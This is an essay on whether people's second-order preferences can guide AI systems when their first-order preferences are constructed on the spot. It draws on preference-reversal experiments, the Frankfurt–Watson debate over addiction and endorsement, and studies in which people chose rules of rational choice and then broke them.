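# Second-order preferences as an anchor when first-order preferences are constructed

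## What second-order preferences are and why they might serve as an anchor

A second-order preference is a preference about preferences. Someone may prefer television to exercise, which is a first-order preference, and also wish they preferred exercise, which is a second-order one. Philosophers began to discuss the idea seriously after Harry Frankfurt described a hierarchy of desires in 1971, and economists and psychologists later borrowed it.

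The idea also bears on the design of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers usually want an AI system to do what its users want. But psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked about it, and that how they are asked affects their answer. A system that asks people what they want, or infers it from their responses to options it presented, may therefore help create the preference it then serves.

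One proposed remedy is to use second-order preferences, which are preferences about which wants to act on, which plans to keep, or how to decide. A person may have settled preferences of this kind even without a settled view about which of two options is better. If so, they could serve as an anchor, meaning something fixed enough to determine which first-order preferences the system should serve. But whatever unsettles first-order preferences might also unsettle second-order ones, so it is worth examining what goes wrong at the first level.

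### A preference reversal

Economists usually assume that a person has a ranking of the options and picks the highest. If so, the method of asking should not affect which option ranks higher, a requirement called procedure invariance. For example, a person who chooses one thing over another should also put a higher price on it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of gambles to break it. Each pair had a safe bet and a long shot with the same, or nearly the same, expected value (the average payoff over many plays). In one pair the bets were these:

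- The safe bet gives a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. Its expected value is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. Its expected value is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The choices split about evenly between safe bets and long shots, but the prices favored the long shots. For every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, 127 students (73%) reversed their preference by putting a higher price on the long shot.

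Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and they made the opposite mismatch in only 3.1%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because careless answers should produce mismatches in both directions. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets. They had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the ratings averaged about 3 whether or not a reversal followed.

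Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people process the same information differently in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. On average, the students' asking prices were $3.56 above expected value for the long shots and about 7 cents below it for the safe bets.

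Such a pattern can cost a person money. Suppose someone prices the pair above in line with those averages, at $7.50 for the long shot and $3.88 for the safe bet, but would rather play the safe bet. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.88. The experimenter now holds both bets again, is $3.62 richer, and can repeat the trades. Economists call such a person a money pump.

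The effect persisted with real stakes. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play the bets for money and reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for a final one. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, with a pair of bets that each had an expected value of nine chips. Of the gamblers who chose the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

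### What Slovic concluded, and a more moderate view

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of attempts to eliminate preference reversals. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study to discredit the finding for economics, but they found reversals anyway. A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of reversals came from people with circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The other 90% came from a gap between choosing and pricing, chiefly because people put high prices on the long shot. These results don't show that the choice is the true preference and the price a mistake, and Slovic doesn't claim that they do.

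Slovic concludes that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions construct their preferences on the spot, using strategies that depend on the task, rather than reading them off a "master list". He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view.

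That goes further than some psychologists would. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, hold that people construct preferences when they are new to a domain and settle them with experience. A first-time parent shopping for a stroller doesn't know whether to want a heavy one, for stability, or a light one, for easy handling, but a parent who has pushed a heavy one for two years does. To study the process in a domain where nobody had experience, Hoeffler and Ariely had 84 students read about, listen to or choose among unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, duration and the number of points earned for enduring them. Preferences settled fastest among students who had faced real trade-offs between sounds.

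Markets seem to have a similar effect. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals in trading experiments that used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or the penalties may have trained them into a pattern, and the result is compatible with both explanations.

Calling a preference "constructed" may also mean either that it changes with context or that a person works it out at the moment of choice. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) argue in *Values and preferences* that preferences are always constructed in the first sense. The second doesn't imply the first, because a person may work out an answer afresh each time and get the same result, as most people do with long division.

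On the moderate view, many everyday preferences are solid enough for an AI system to serve as they are. The problem is new and difficult choices, which are the ones people tend to want help with.

### Wants about wants, commitments and standards

Writers use "second-order preference" (or "meta-preference") for at least three different things, and an AI system would have to handle each differently.

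The textbook case of a second-order preference is a want about a want. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey described a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. A change in behaviour alone does not satisfy such a want. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, illustrates this with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. When her husband asks why she didn't just tell him to do them, she answers that he should want to.

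An endorsed commitment is a plan, value or rule that a person affirms on reflection and wants their later choices to follow. Someone may resolve never to lend money to relatives and keep to it for decades, while still feeling tempted to lend every time a cousin asks. A person can keep the commitment without losing the temptation, as long as they don't give in to it.

Deliberative standards, such as consistency and hearing both sides before deciding, concern how a person reasons or chooses, whatever the subject. They are not sharply distinct from commitments. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, treats a person's values as policies about what to attend to when choosing, which makes them something of both.

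The gambling experiments included an early test of a deliberative standard. After the real-money sessions, Lichtenstein and Slovic had the experimenter interview 11 of the 14 students, point out their reversals and urge them to reconsider. Six changed one or more answers after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter took them through the money pump. Two refused to change any answers and insisted that the originals reflected their true feelings. One student who had reversed admitted that his two ways of judging bets did not agree, but called them "sound enough" for betting and said he would keep them.

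So not everyone accepted even a standard as uncontroversial as consistency. It is hard to tell whether the nine who gave way had cared about consistency all along and failed to notice the lapse, or acquired the standard during the interview from an experimenter whose comments became more directive the longer they resisted.

### The size of a second-order preference

*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) defines a second-order preference as a relation that compares possible rankings of the options on a menu. A person with a complete second-order preference would therefore have to be able to compare any two of those rankings. In Ji's sense, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one held it.

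Ignoring ties, a person can rank three options, such as exercise, reading and television, in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. A second-order preference orders those six rankings from the one the person would most like to have to the one they would least like to have, which can be done in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. With ten options there are 3,628,800 rankings to put in order, and nobody stores a list that long.

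This doesn't yet show that people make up their second-order preferences when asked. The figure of 720 counts the second-order preferences that are possible, and any one person has at most one of them. Moreover, a short rule can generate a long list. Ji proves that, under his axioms, a single ideal ranking with a value attached to each option fixes the whole order. One goes through the options two at a time, notes which of the two a given ranking would pick, and adds up the ideal values of the picks. Suppose that a person's ideal values are 4 for exercise, 2 for reading and 1 for television:

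| Ranking, best to worst | Exercise or reading | Exercise or television | Reading or television | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, reading, television | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Exercise, television, reading | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Reading, exercise, television | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Television, exercise, reading | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Reading, television, exercise | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Television, reading, exercise | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

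Three numbers are enough to order all six rankings, but knowing only the order of the three activities is not. If the value of reading rises from 2 to 3, the ideal ranking stays the same, but "reading, exercise, television" (now 10) overtakes "exercise, television, reading" (still 9). Someone might be certain that exercise is best and television worst and still not know which of those two imperfect rankings they prefer. If asked, they would have to work it out, and the method of asking could again affect their answer. So at least some second-order preferences are also formed on demand.

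Ji's axioms do not remove this worry, because they assume that second-order preferences are complete (any two alternatives can be compared) and transitive (the comparisons never run in a circle). This assumption is standard in decision theory, but the gambling experiments cast doubt on whether first-order preferences are orderly in this way.

A further complication is that Ji's model values a single choice relative to its menu. The worth of choosing option *x* from menu *A* is *v*(*x*) − *v*(*r*(*A*)), where *v* is the ideal value of an option and *r*(*A*) is a reference option on that menu, which may change when the menu does. For example, someone dividing money between himself and a stranger may take pride in picking a fair split over a selfish one. If the menu also includes a third split that leaves both people better off, picking it is just the obvious choice, and he no longer feels that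 pride. If people do judge their own choices in this way, whoever draws up the menu has some influence over their second-order preferences as well.

### Deferring to the higher level

The proposal for AI is roughly that an assistant gathers evidence about what a user prefers and acts on that preference if it stays the same across different ways of asking. If the preference changes depending on how the assistant asks, the assistant considers what the user wants to want, has committed to, or regards as deciding well, and acts on the first-order preference that fits best. Several designs for AI systems include some version of this step.

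Suppose an assistant manages a small gambling budget for one of the 127 students. If it learns from his prices, it will buy him long shots, but if it learns from his choices, it will often buy safe bets. If the student doesn't decide which evidence counts, the developer will have decided in advance, probably without noticing. Asking the student which of his two responses he would want the assistant to follow at least lets him make that decision.

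Slovic takes a similar view of how to improve decisions. He writes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome", and he wants that process to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. If someone has no prior ranking to uncover, we can still judge how well they arrived at one, and their own standards seem a reasonable basis for that judgment.

For all of this, a person needs only the parts of a second-order preference that an assistant will use, rather than the complete kind Ji describes. Those parts must be present when the assistant needs them and suited to how it uses them.

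### Four tests for an anchor

An anchor should meet at least four conditions: it should exist before anyone asks about it, stay stable when someone asks again, be independent of the party it guides, and settle the choice at hand.

One test of a second-order preference is whether it existed before anyone asked about it. A smoker who tells a survey that she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes passes if she complained of the craving to her sister last spring. A man who agrees, when the survey asks, that he would like to enjoy opera more fails if he had never thought about it before. His own impression is weak evidence, because choices can feel as though they come from a genuine prior preference whatever their actual basis, as Sela and Simonson (2025) describe in *The feeling of preference*. Past behaviour is also limited evidence. *Through the looking glass of choice*, a dissertation from the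 University of California San Diego, argues that choices can mask a conflict between the preferences people have and the ones they wish they had, just as the smoker's cigarette purchases would not have revealed her wish.

Stability is easier to check. A vegetarian's wish that meat had no appeal for him is stable if he reports it in both January and June, whether he is hungry or full. Someone who resolves every evening to become an early riser, but no longer sees the point at five every morning, does not have a stable preference. Even a stable preference may not have existed before the person was asked about it. Hoeffler and Ariely found that making a choice, and making it repeatedly, increased the stability of preferences. A person may therefore keep giving the same answer because he already held the preference or because being asked the first time fixed it.

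Independence matters because the party that takes guidance from a preference, such as a doctor, is often well placed to shape it. If a patient signed a refusal of blood transfusions on religious grounds years before meeting the surgeon, that preference is independent of the surgeon. A patient's declaration that he wants to be a fighter is not independent, however sincere, if the surgeon has just described the operation as fighting and the alternative as giving up. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on this point. If patients form their preferences while a physician is informing them, the physician is helping to construct those preferences, and the usual picture of a neutral adviser to an autonomous patient is wrong. An AI assistant that asks users about their deeper values is in the same position as the physician.

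The last test of an anchor is whether it helps a person choose between the options she faces. A recovering drinker who wants to be someone who doesn't drink can use that wish to choose between beer and lemonade. But a father who wants above all to be a good parent can't use his to choose between two decent schools, even if it is old, steady and entirely his own. Deliberative standards such as consistency seem especially prone to this failure. If a student chose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot, wanting to be consistent tells him that one of the two answers has to change, but not which one.

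## The addict who wants not to want the drug: does endorsement carry authority?

A second-order preference could pass all four tests for an anchor and still be no better a guide than the preference it is about. Since Frankfurt's 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), philosophers have argued about whether what a person wants to want should take priority over what he wants. Much of the argument has been about drug addicts.

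### Three addicts and a physician

Frankfurt's essay begins with a physician who treats addicts but isn't one himself. He thinks he would help his patients more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to have a desire for the drug. He doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly make sure that he can't. His desire to crave the drug is a second-order desire, but an assistant that treated it as an instruction and fetched him the drug would have misunderstood him.

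Frankfurt therefore singles out second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves the person to act. A man has such a volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to win out over his other desires. He must already have some desire to concentrate, because he can't coherently want a desire to move him while lacking it. The physician's wish to desire the drug doesn't imply that he already desires it. A person with a second-order volition sides with one of his existing desires against others, which a person with only a second-order desire need not do.

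Frankfurt then compares addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail, though it never does. Frankfurt thinks this addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, because he has sided with the other desire.

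Another addict may be just as torn between taking the drug and refraining, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, meaning a creature without second-order volitions. All nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be intelligent and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to move him to act.

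The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving faded he would try to renew it. Frankfurt says his will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt also says the addict takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own by endorsing it.

All three addicts take the drug, and a system that learned only from their behavior would supply all of them, though only the unwilling addict would have a complaint. So the hierarchy of desires captures something that a ranking of wants by strength leaves out. It is less clear that endorsement carries authority. Frankfurt allows in a note that a person may be capricious and irresponsible in forming second-order volitions, and that these are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

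### Watson's objection

Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires can't explain why the unwilling addict's desire to refrain is more truly his own than the craving is. Frankfurt's explanation is that the addict has a second-order volition in favor of refraining. But a second-order volition is itself a desire, and being about the other desires doesn't by itself give it authority over them. The addict might be a wanton about his second-order volition, not caring whether it wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care whether his craving does.

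Perhaps he does care, because he has a third-order desire for his second-order volition to prevail. The same question then arises about the third-order desire, and about each one above it. Either the series never ends or it stops somewhere, and there should be a reason if it stops at the second level.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem in his 1971 essay. He says that only common sense and perhaps fatigue limit the series of higher-order desires, but that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher levels. If a man wants without reservation or conflict to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, the question of whether he wants to want this doesn't arise.

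Watson replies that if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to consider desires of any higher order, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment is more than a refusal, the authority comes from the commitment rather than from the hierarchy. A person can also commit himself directly to a course of action, such as staying off the drug, rather than to one of his desires.

Watson thinks people generally ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. Once someone has concluded that he should refrain, his reasons for refraining are also reasons to want the desire to refrain to prevail. His second-order volition is a by-product of his judgment about what to do. This seems right for most decisions. A parent deciding whether to move to another city thinks about schools and rents and hardly at all about her desires. His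 account is less obviously right for addiction or envy, where the desire itself is the problem.

Watson replaces the hierarchy with a distinction between valuing something and desiring it. A woman who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath desires to do it but sees no value in it at all, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends he would say define a good and defensible life, if he were calm and not deceiving himself.

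Values are a better place to stop than second-order desires. A person can disown some of his values only from the standpoint of his other values, so he cannot disown them all at once. But Watson admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have an articulate conception of the good. He also points out that some desires color a person's judgment while they last, so that he sincerely thinks a thing worthwhile when, and only when, he craves it. What a person says he values may therefore depend on the occasion as much as the price he puts on a gamble does.

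### Frankfurt's later replies

Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988). *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) reports that he conceded that a desire does not get its authority from being of a higher order, and tried to say where the authority does come from. He used an analogy with arithmetic. Someone who works out a sum could go on checking it forever, but stopping and adopting the answer is not arbitrary if he has no conflicting results and no doubts, and expects any further accurate check to agree. Similarly, a commitment is decisive if the person making it believes that no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind. By deciding on a desire he makes it fully his own, and a rival desire that he rejects becomes what Frankfurt calls an outlaw.

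This stops the regress, much as people stop checking a sum. But each check of a sum is evidence about its correct answer, and it is harder to say what repeated reviews of a desire are evidence about. If they are evidence that the addict has good reasons to stay off the drug, then the authority comes from those reasons, which is close to Watson's view. If there is no such fact, then his confidence that later reviews will agree is only a prediction that he won't change his mind, and a stubborn man could predict that about himself very accurately.

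Holton (2009), in the lecture notes *Identification*, adds that decisions don't guarantee coherence, because they can run in a circle. Suppose a man prefers painting to earning more money, earning to rest, and rest to painting, and that he permanently rejects each desire that loses a comparison. If he first compares painting with earning, he rejects earning, and then rest beats painting. If he first compares earning with rest, he rejects rest, and then painting beats earning. If he first compares rest with painting, he rejects painting, and then earning beats rest. His "decisive" commitment depends on which pair he considers first, much as the gambling students' preferences depended on whether they were choosing or pricing.

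The decision may also be less honest than it looks. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but also notices a spiteful desire to injure him. By siding with the desire to compliment, the man makes the spiteful one external to himself. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recasts him as a student whose rival has received a higher grade, and asks why he wants to compliment the rival. Perhaps he wants to hide his jealousy and appear decent, to himself as well as to others, in which case his endorsement mostly reveals how he would like to look.

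Peeters borrows from the philosopher David Velleman, who compares identification to repression. Freud's patient the Rat Man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. On Velleman's reading, disowning the hatred made him ill, rather than the hatred itself. Peeters concludes that nobody can become a person through identification without deceiving himself. This conclusion is too strong, since the unwilling addict knows he has the craving he disowns, but the comparison is a good reason not to accept every disavowal without question.

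In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt gave up the idea that a decision makes a desire the person's own. The person must instead be wholehearted, meaning that his higher-order attitudes don't conflict, which is the case when he is satisfied with them. Satisfaction is a state of the whole mind in which the person has no interest in making changes, rather than a judgment that all is well.

Because satisfaction is the absence of a tendency rather than another attitude, it raises no further question at the next level. Of Frankfurt's answers, this one stops the regress most cleanly. But Rostbøll argues that it creates a serious problem, because the satisfied person now looks very much like the wanton. They still differ, since the satisfied person has a higher-order desire that endorses what he does. Watson, however, asked why that desire should have any authority, and the person's lack of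 restlessness doesn't answer that question. Someone may lose interest in changing himself because he has thought the matter through, or because he is depressed or on sedatives.

In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, Taylor traces the failure to Frankfurt's reliance on a person's attitudes toward his own desires, and proposes an objective analysis instead. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic, and argues that critics who ask for normative foundations often miss Frankfurt's aim, which was to shift the discussion toward how people avoid being passive in what they care about. That may well be right about Frankfurt, but anyone who wants to use endorsement to decide between a person's conflicting wants still needs the foundations.

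### One ordering instead of two levels

Second-order preferences could matter even if they have no special rank. One view of instrumental rationality, the choice of means to one's ends, places them in a single ordering with everything else a person cares about. On this view, they bear only on actions that change or maintain her preferences. They don't override first-order preferences or give extra weight to the ones she would like to have.

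Suppose that a smoker assigns these values to four situations:

| | She craves cigarettes | She has no craving |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 6 | 1 |
| She abstains | 4 | 10 |

While the addict has the craving, she prefers smoking to abstaining (6 against 4). Her second-order preference is to be someone who abstains without a craving rather than someone who smokes with one (10 against 6). These preferences don't contradict each other, because they compare different pairs of situations. If nothing can be done about the craving tonight, smoking is the better option by her own ranking, and her second-order preference doesn't change that. If a clinic offers to remove the craving, her second-order preference gives her a reason to accept, and she should do so as long as the burden of treatment is less than 4.

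If the second-order preference did override the first-order one, she would have to abstain tonight while still craving the drug. She values that situation at 4, and she would be choosing it because she values a different situation at 10, even though abstaining tonight doesn't bring that one about. Giving abstinence a bonus because she would like to prefer it makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. Abstaining may weaken the craving over time, in which case it is a partial treatment and can be ranked as one in the single ordering.

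A rule that second-order preferences override first-order ones would also give too much weight to passing wishes. A frugal woman who has just seen a friend's holiday photographs may wish she preferred spending to saving. It would be odd if that wish obliged her to spend her savings.

One objection is that the unwilling addict thinks he shouldn't take the drug tonight, whether or not he craves it. If so, his table differs from the smoker's, because he assigns a higher value to abstaining with the craving than to giving in to it. When he takes the drug, he goes against his own ordering. The act is wrong by his own standards because he judges that he shouldn't take the drug, not because he wishes his desires were different. This brings the single ordering close to Watson's position.

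This seems more plausible than the override as an account of what it is rational to do, but the table is hard to fill in. A woman who has smoked since she was fifteen has no adult experience of life without the craving, so her 10 is a guess, and she may well construct it on the spot.

### Wanting not to want, or thinking it bad

People often say "I wish I didn't want this" and "this is bad for me" together, but either can be true without the other. Frankfurt's physician wants to desire a drug that he has no wish to take. A man may believe that rich desserts are bad for him but have no wish to stop enjoying them, and he would regard losing his appetite as a misfortune. Watson describes a similar case, in which flavorless capsules provide nourishment and eliminate hunger, and most people would feel that they had lost something worth having.

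The difference matters because a belief should depend on evidence. A harmless cigarette would remove a smoker's objection to her craving if she objects only because of her lungs, but not if she dislikes being controlled by any craving. An assistant that takes her to mean only "smoking is bad for me" might reasonably offer facts about the risks, but those facts are little use to someone who already accepts them and is asking for help to stop wanting cigarettes.

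One way to separate people who want not to want cigarettes from people who merely think smoking is harmful is to ask whether they would take a free, safe pill that removes the craving and does nothing else. The first group has a reason to take it, while the second may see no particular point, especially if they have no trouble resisting. But an answer about an imaginary pill is weaker evidence than any effort someone has already made to overcome the craving, as the unwilling addict does when he tries everything he can think of.

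Watson holds that to value something is in part to want it, and that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, that would count against his holding it. So someone who sincerely judges that he should refrain from taking the drug will have some desire to refrain, though he needn't have a desire about his desires.

Watson also describes attitudes that sound like values but are not. A man raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still feel averse to it when he no longer sees any justification for staying married. He may use moral language and feel guilty, but the aversion, like a craving, persists independently of his judgment. "Smoking is a filthy habit" could also express an attitude left over from upbringing, so the wording of an answer is poor evidence that it expresses a value.

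*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) considers applying Frankfurt's account to beliefs. A belief would be a person's own if she wanted to have it, or if she wanted it to be effective in what she does. The paper finds neither version very plausible, and its own account gives a crucial role to a higher-order belief. It seems right about wanting. A shopkeeper may badly want to believe that his business will survive, but that doesn't make the belief any more his own, and if anything it makes the belief suspect. If wanting can't confer authority on a belief, a defender of the hierarchy has to explain why it can confer authority on a desire.

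### An implanted endorsement

Suppose a manufacturer secretly doses a man with a compound that gives him both a craving for its product and a wish for that craving to move him. He wakes up a willing addict. He has no inner conflict, would renew the craving if it faded, and has no interest in changing. On structural accounts of autonomy, whether a person is autonomous depends only on how his present attitudes fit together. This man therefore counts as just as autonomous as a willing addict whom nobody tampered with, whether the account requires commitment, decision or satisfaction.

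Watson raises the problem in his introduction to *Free Will*, where he asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to like their lot, might have effective second-order volitions. He adds in a note that the point applies equally to his own account, because the state could have implanted values instead of volitions.

Frankfurt thinks his account can accommodate such cases. In a note to the 1971 essay, he imagines that someone else has deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible, and compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. This is a defensible account of blame. But it would be strange to let the person who caused the addiction keep supplying the man because he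 endorses his addiction, since that person would be citing the result of their own actions as permission.

A defender of the structural view can reply that if an outside origin were enough to discredit an endorsement, an ordinary upbringing would discredit nearly all of them. According to Rostbøll, Frankfurt holds that nobody causes his own character to exist, and that a person can take responsibility for his character only by identifying with it.

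Historical accounts are meant to separate the upbringing from the dosing by looking at how an attitude arose. The philosopher John Christman asks whether the person resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted it if he had paid attention to the process. The person must be able to reflect on this rationally, without self-deception or influences that inhibit reflection. The dosed man would presumably have resisted. A pianist who looks back on years of compulsory practice without objection can count her love of music as her own.

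The philosopher Alfred Mele compares two gifted academics. Ann became a tireless worker through her own choices. Beth was easygoing until her dean hired brainwashers, who gave her Ann's values without her knowledge. The two now have matching attitudes, so on a structural account they are equally autonomous. Mele denies that Beth is autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life.

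Christman's test is vulnerable to a version of Watson's regress. The dosed man has to judge the process by some standard, and we then have to ask where he got it. A thorough manufacturer would have implanted a fondness for being dosed as well. Requiring that nothing inhibit his reflection helps only somewhat, because he may reflect fluently from implanted premises. Mele's test does better here, since it concerns what happened to the person and not what he now thinks of it. But it is hard to say what counts as bypassing. Brainwashing does and a good argument doesn't, but an advertising jingle or a charismatic teacher is harder to classify. Some bypassing is also unobjectionable. An unwilling addict might arrange for a doctor to remove his craving while he sleeps, and Mele makes an exception for cases that people arrange for themselves.

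Rostbøll also thinks that freedom depends on how a person came to be satisfied, so satisfaction is not sufficient for freedom, though it may be necessary. A trace of this idea appears even in the 1971 essay, where Frankfurt says that a person can feel a lack of freedom when he realizes that his will matches his second-order volitions by "only a happy chance" and not through his own doing.

If the history of an endorsement matters, interviewing the person more carefully will not settle whether his endorsement deserves to be followed. The dosed man answers sincerely and gives the same answer every time. Someone would need a record of how he came to hold his view, and his own memory is not reliable enough, since people will defend positions they never took. An assistant that had talked with him every day for years might have such a record, but those conversations would also be part of how he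 came to hold his view.

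## People who choose rules for their own choices and then break them

Asking people about an endorsement reveals little about where it came from, but an experimenter can at least control the order in which they endorse rules and make choices. She can ask people which rules they want their choices to follow, then have them choose, and then show them where they broke a rule. Economists have done this with the axioms of rational choice, such as the requirement that preferences not run in a circle. Each axiom is a deliberative standard that a person may accept or reject. The economists wanted to know whether people who violate an axiom have made a mistake by their own standards or don't want to follow it.

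### An argument that failed to persuade

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage some hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers violated an axiom of his own theory. Savage later changed his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

The following choices are of the same type. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the ticket determines what she wins:

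| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| First choice, risky option | $14 | $0 | $10 |
| Second choice, safe option | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Second choice, risky option | $14 | $0 | $0 |

Savage's axiom, the sure-thing principle, is that outcomes a decision can't affect should not influence it. Within each choice, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, and tickets 1 to 25 offer the same prizes in both choices. She should therefore take the safe option both times or the risky option both times. However, the safe option is tempting in the first choice, where it guarantees $10, and the risky option is tempting in the second, where the most likely prize is nothing anyway. One defense of mixing them is that a person who gives up a certain $10 and draws ticket 23 will blame herself in a way she wouldn't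 in the second choice.

In 1974, Slovic and fellow psychologist Amos Tversky gave problems of this kind to 29 people, then showed them arguments for and against their choices and let them choose again. Few revised their answers, as Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) note in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. The result became a standard reason for thinking that people who violate the axiom do so deliberately. However, the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*.

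The economists Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with real money and larger samples, in studies from 2024 and 2025. According to Herweg and colleagues, participants read statements that challenged the choices they had just made in those particular gambles, and they often stood by their violations. In the 2024 study, just over half of the people who had violated the principle switched to following it after reading the case for it, but more than a third of those who had followed it abandoned it after reading the case against it, so the total number of violations barely changed.

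This counts against the idea that people already hold Savage's principle and only need a reminder. If they did, an argument against it should have been much less persuasive. But these participants encountered the principle in an economist's argument about choices they had already made, so their view of the principle is hard to separate from their reaction to criticism.

### Paying people to choose a rule

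Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow, and then had them make choices that could break those rules. The study covered six axioms, of which transitivity and independence are the most discussed.

Transitivity means that someone who chooses lottery A over lottery B, and B over C, also chooses A over C.

Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leave a person's preference between them unchanged. Suppose someone prefers a certain $10 to an 80% chance of $14. If she will receive her pick with a probability of only 25%, and nothing otherwise, she faces a 25% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $14, and independence requires her still to prefer the chance of $10. In symbols, if she prefers *p* to *q*, then for any third lottery *r* and any probability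 λ above zero, she should prefer λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* to λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*. Both choices in the ticket table have this form, with λ = 0.25. In the first choice, *r* is a certain $10, and in the second it is nothing.

The experiment had three stages. In the first, participants saw each rule as a diagram in which colored circles stood for lotteries, and decided whether to have the rule determine their choices or to choose for themselves. They had to wait at least 30 seconds before answering, and they knew only that the lotteries would pay between $0 and $30.

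Whether participants selected a rule could affect their earnings. If transitivity was drawn for payment, a participant who had selected that rule and had chosen A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. If she hadn't selected it, she would choose between A and C herself. Selecting a rule therefore meant giving up control over a choice she had not yet seen, which people generally dislike.

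Participants also saw a reversed version of each axiom, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call a control axiom. Under reversed transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C gets C rather than A. Under reversed independence, adding the same extra chance to both options flips the choice. If people selected rules to please the experimenter, to save themselves a decision, or because the diagrams confused them, they should select the controls about as often as the axioms. The controls can't rule out that people selected the axioms to look sensible, because reversed transitivity looks silly.

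In the second stage, participants made 33 lottery choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the questions from earlier studies in which many people had violated the axioms, so the violation rates are not an estimate of how often people break these rules in ordinary life.

In the third stage, when participants' lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they saw both on the same screen. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The wording was neutral, and revising didn't cancel the original decisions, any of which could still determine the payment. Participants faced six conflicts on average.

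### What the students did

About 85% of participants selected each axiom, compared with about 10% for the controls. Sixty percent selected all six axioms, and 65% never selected a control.

Selecting an axiom did not predict obeying it. Participants broke axioms they had selected 30% of the time and axioms they had not selected 24% of the time, a gap that could be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Someone who agrees with a rule and trusts herself to follow it gains little by selecting it, so not everyone who declined a rule rejected it. Even so, if the axioms were already guiding people's choices, one would expect those who selected them to break them at least a little less often.

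The table gives the results of the third stage. Three of the axioms in it are simple to describe:

- Irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when C is not available.
- Consistency: someone who picks A over B always does so.
- Branch independence: a part that two lotteries share doesn't affect the choice between them, as with tickets 26 to 100 above.

Stochastic dominance requires a person to choose one lottery over another if, for every amount of money, the first gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more.

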